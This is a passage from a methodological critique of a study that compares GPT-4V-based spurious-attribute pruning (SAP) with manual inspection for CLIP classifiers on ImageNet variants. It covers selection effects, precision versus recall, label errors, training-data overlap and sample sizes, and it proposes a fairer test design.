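Tian and colleagues may have renamed some categories. "Freight truck" could stand for "trailer truck", or for "pickup truck" in ImageNet-R. Renaming cannot explain the laptop or the mountain bike, because neither of the smaller datasets has a similar category. The researchers also cannot have counted the missing datasets as zero, because a four-variant average with two zeros could not exceed 50% and theirs are all above 75%. The "average over four variants" most likely covers only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch for at least some categories.

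A test without ImageNet-A has fewer images, and it also leaves out the photographs on which the usual surroundings should help least. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A to contain few pictures that a classifier can identify from simple spurious cues. They discarded a picture if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers classified it correctly in any of ten crops, or gave the correct category a probability above 15%. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 downloaded pictures to 8,925, and a further filter and manual selection reduced those to 80. Half of what remains in a test without ImageNet-A is ImageNetV2, where the usual surroundings should help about as much as in ImageNet itself.

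### How the choice of examples affects the result

If SAP and manual inspection were equally good, SAP would lead in about half of all categories by chance, leaving ties aside. If someone chooses four categories in advance, the probability that SAP leads in all of them is one in 16. If someone tests 12 categories and picks four to present afterwards, the probability that at least four of the 12 favour SAP is 93%.

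Nothing in the paper suggests that Tian and colleagues picked the four categories to favour SAP, but the appendix presents the same four as examples of "typical spurious attributes found by SAP". If the researchers chose them because SAP's lists looked sensible, they were less likely to include categories where GPT-4V misread the pictures or the weights were misleading. This would favour SAP, even if unintentionally, because nobody selected the categories for the quality of the manual lists.

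The four categories are also unusually easy for the classifier. CPL with its full attribute pool scored 76% to 81% on them, compared with an average of 58% over all categories for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. This is another sign that the four are not representative of ImageNet, but it does not explain their large gains, because an easy category leaves fewer errors to correct.

Vivid examples are a reasonable way to explain a method. Mountain bikes photographed on forest trails make the problem easy to see, and deleting "trees" probably helps there more than in most categories.

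### When one category gains at another's expense

The test measures only the recall of the category whose text changed, which ignores other things that the classifier assigns to that category. Precision covers these mistakes. It is the share of the pictures labelled "freight truck" that really show one. If $TP$ is the number of trucks labelled as trucks, $FN$ the number of trucks labelled as something else, and $FP$ the number of other things labelled as trucks, then

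$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Suppose a classifier has to sort 60 pictures of freight trucks and 60 of freight cars, the railway wagons. After someone deletes a few words from the truck's text, its answers might change as follows:

| True category | Labelled truck, before | Labelled freight car, before | Labelled truck, after | Labelled freight car, after |
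|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight truck | 48 | 12 | 53 | 7 |
| Freight car | 9 | 51 | 15 | 45 |

Recall for trucks rises from 80.0% to 88.3%, about as much as it did for SAP in the real test. A chart of truck recall would show this improvement but not the drops in precision for trucks (from 84.2% to 77.9%), recall for freight cars (from 85.0% to 75.0%) and overall accuracy (from 82.5% to 81.7%).

A change like this can happen even if the new text describes trucks no better than the old one. If the edit raises the truck text's similarity to every image by 0.01, at a temperature of 0.01 it multiplies the odds of "truck" against any other category by about 2.7. The classifier then labels more trucks correctly, but it also mislabels more images of other things as trucks.

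With 1,000 categories, an edit can badly hurt performance on the edited category while barely changing overall accuracy. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch together have nearly 61,000 images, about 60 per category. If the edit makes the classifier label one in a thousand of the other images as trucks, that adds about 61 false trucks. With the 9 already in the example, precision would fall from 84% to 43%. Even if the classifier had labelled all 61 correctly before the edit, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.09 points.

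This could be one reason why the four categories gained more than seven times as much as CPL did over all categories. When every category's text changes, general shifts in similarity partly cancel out, and each image wrongly assigned to one category counts as an error for another. Tian and colleagues do not report precision, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect could also influence the comparison between the lists. If SAP deleted more words than the human judges did, it probably changed the texts more, and some of its extra recall may have come with more errors on other categories' images.

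### Overlapping categories and wrong labels

Recall also depends on the labels in the test set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images that researchers usually use to measure ImageNet accuracy. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no ImageNet category.

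*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same answer. The original scoring marks a classifier wrong if it calls a laptop a notebook computer. Under that scoring, editing the text for "laptop" can move pictures between the two categories and change the measured accuracy, even though the classifier recognises the object equally well. SAP's lead for the laptop is about one image, so a single picture moving in this way would account for it.

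Some of SAP's spurious attributes are also ImageNet categories, such as "mouse", which it lists for the laptop, and "traffic light", which it lists for the truck. In one picture that ImageNet labels only as a computer mouse, Volkov and colleagues found seven other categories, including a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. They say the original label typically reflects the search that found the picture and often doesn't name the most prominent object. If a photograph labelled "laptop" also shows a mouse, the answer "mouse" may be correct but counts as an error. Deleting "mouse" from the laptop's text could change which of two correct answers the classifier gives.

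The shifted test sets have similar problems. To estimate how many of their labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues used images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agreed. They measured how often the agreed answer contradicted the corrected ImageNet labels, and how often it contradicted the labels of each shifted set. They multiplied the difference between the two rates by the number of agreed images. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rates were 4.74% and 13.38%, and the models agreed on 33,120 images, so at least 2,861 labels should be wrong. The results for the four variants were:

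| Test set | Images | Mislabelled, at least | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

At these rates, an average category would have about three mislabelled images among its 60, while SAP and manual inspection differ by one or two images. The method assumes that the two models make shared mistakes as often on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for sketches, where both models may misread the same crude drawing, so the figures may not be lower bounds.

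Correcting labels can change accuracy by as much as SAP's lead. Three vision-language models from the SigLIP family gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points with the new ImageNet labels. Part of this gain comes from accepting any of several correct answers, which is also a reason to doubt small differences under the original scoring. Wrong labels affect both lists and do not obviously favour either. Their effects would partly cancel out over 1,000 categories, but may not over four.

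### What CLIP may have seen before

The variants are shifted relative to the 16 ImageNet photographs per category used for few-shot training, but perhaps not relative to CLIP's original training data, which came from the internet and presumably included many drawings and paintings.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* describes the same problem with another model. Training on about a thousand times as much data, taken from Instagram, lowered its error rate on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Artistic renditions are common on Instagram, and the paper concludes that one must examine the model's training images to tell whether ImageNet-R is a real shift for it. Training another model on ten times as much data, from a larger version of ImageNet, lowered the error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%. This suggests that the content of the Instagram pictures mattered as well as their number, although the two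 experiments used different networks. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images either.

CLIP may have seen some of the test pictures during its original training. High accuracy on sketches therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has learned from photographs alone to recognise trucks without roads. This problem affects the comparison between SAP and manual inspection less, because both use the same CLIP model. But if CLIP recognises a picture from its original training, it will probably classify it correctly with either list, so such pictures enlarge the test set without helping to distinguish the lists.

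### Unequal conditions for people and GPT-4V

The people who made the manual lists had also designed SAP, and they knew which lists it had produced. Many attributes, such as the jet of water from a fireboat, are hard to classify, and expectations can influence how even a careful and fair judge classifies them.

The judges also saw only five images per category, while SAP could draw on all 16 training images. A cue that appears in 20% of a category's photographs has a 33% chance of being absent from five random ones, but only a 3% chance with 16. In the paper's experiment on the number of images, SAP followed by SAS scored 1.0 to 1.3 points lower on new categories when GPT-4V was given four images instead of 16. That experiment used a different training method and more training data, so the figures do not apply directly here, but they suggest that the number of images could account for a substantial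 part of SAP's 2.50-point lead.

The rule for doubtful cases may have made the manual lists shorter. An attribute that the judges marked "Unsure" stayed in the pool, but the published question for GPT-4V about whether an object belongs to the category has no such option. If people were unsure about "basket" for a mountain bike and GPT-4V's answer was no, only SAP could have deleted it from the pool.

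The judges' use of ChatGPT also complicates the comparison, because wherever they followed its advice, the manual list was partly a language model's. This could hide a real difference between human and automatic judgement, in either direction.

### Equal accuracy from different lists

Even a large, fair accuracy test would not show that people and SAP had found the same attributes. One list might help the classifier with trucks in drawings and the other with trucks in car parks. If each list corrected five of 60 images, the accuracies would be the same even though the corrected images were different.

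In their threshold experiment, Tian and colleagues used either every non-core attribute or only those with a weight of at least 0.4. Accuracy on new categories differed by no more than 0.20 points, even though the stricter list leaves out many attributes, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that two lists agree.

One can compare the lists directly by dividing the number of shared attributes by the number on either list. SAP's list for the freight truck is "road", "street", "trees" and "traffic light". If a person had listed "road", "trees", "sky" and "parked cars", the two lists would share two of six attributes, or 33%. Treating "road" and "street" as one attribute would raise this to 40%, so the measure needs a rule for synonyms. It does not show which list is right, but it would show whether similar accuracies come from similar lists.

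### A better comparison

A stronger test would cover all 1,000 ImageNet categories on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, and the 200 available categories on each of the other two variants, with separate results for each. Researchers who also want a few examples could choose categories that exist in all four variants. Hummingbirds are in all four, with about 250 test images in total if their numbers are average. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers strongly associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and snow with shovels. Garbage trucks and shovels are also in ImageNet-A.

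People and the program should judge the same attributes. The researchers could combine CPL's attributes with GPT-4V's suggestions, shuffle them, and have both people and the program judge each one using the same 16 images. This would separate the ability to think of an attribute from the ability to classify it. Both should have the same options, including "Unsure", and the people should not consult a language model.

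The judges should be people outside the research team who do not know where each attribute came from. Volkov and colleagues show how to prepare them. They trained seven annotators on deliberately difficult categories and let them begin only after their work met a set standard. Later, they checked consistency by giving several annotators the same images without telling them. The annotators' questions repeatedly exposed gaps in the instructions, which the researchers then revised. A comparison of attribute lists would need a similar trial round to settle cases such as the fireboat's jet before the real judgements begin. For aircraft or flowers, the judges should include experts. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels for such specialised categories.

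Disputed attributes could go to a second round modelled on the work of Kisel and colleagues. When GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels, annotators looked at the image again alongside anonymous answers from GPT-4o, another model, the original dataset and the first round of relabelling. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, they switched to GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. Neither people's first answers nor the model's are therefore a perfect standard. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that seeing predictions may influence annotators even when the source is hidden. Annotators should therefore complete the first round without seeing any predictions, and the researchers should publish how often people agreed before the second.

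The next step is to remove the attributes on each list from the same classifier, using the same training runs for the manual list, SAP's list, the second-round list and a random set of attributes similar in number and influence. The researchers should report overall accuracy, and precision and recall for each category. The scoring should accept "notebook computer" for a laptop and any correct answer for a picture with several objects. Testing on photographs and drawings made after CLIP was trained would show whether the results depend on pictures that may have been in its training data.

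The number of images needed depends on how often the lists lead to different answers. Suppose that for 4% of images, one list produces a right answer and the other a wrong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead at the usual 5% threshold, a test would need roughly:

| True lead | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 500 |
| 1 point | 3,100 |
| One-third of a point | 28,000 |

The four-category test had about 240 images, but ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch together have 60,889. That is enough to detect a lead of a third of a point, which SAP might have across all categories. Results for images in the same category may change together when the category's text changes, so the researchers should calculate the uncertainty by category. They could draw 1,000 categories at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference between the lists, and repeat this several thousand times.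 The middle 95% of the results would give an interval for SAP's lead.

To show that the methods are "comparable", the researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a difference they would still consider unimportant. If they chose half a point, the interval would have to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With 60,889 independent images and the same 4% rate, the interval would extend only about 0.16 points on either side of the measured difference, so the test could establish practical equality even if the interval were actually twice as wide.
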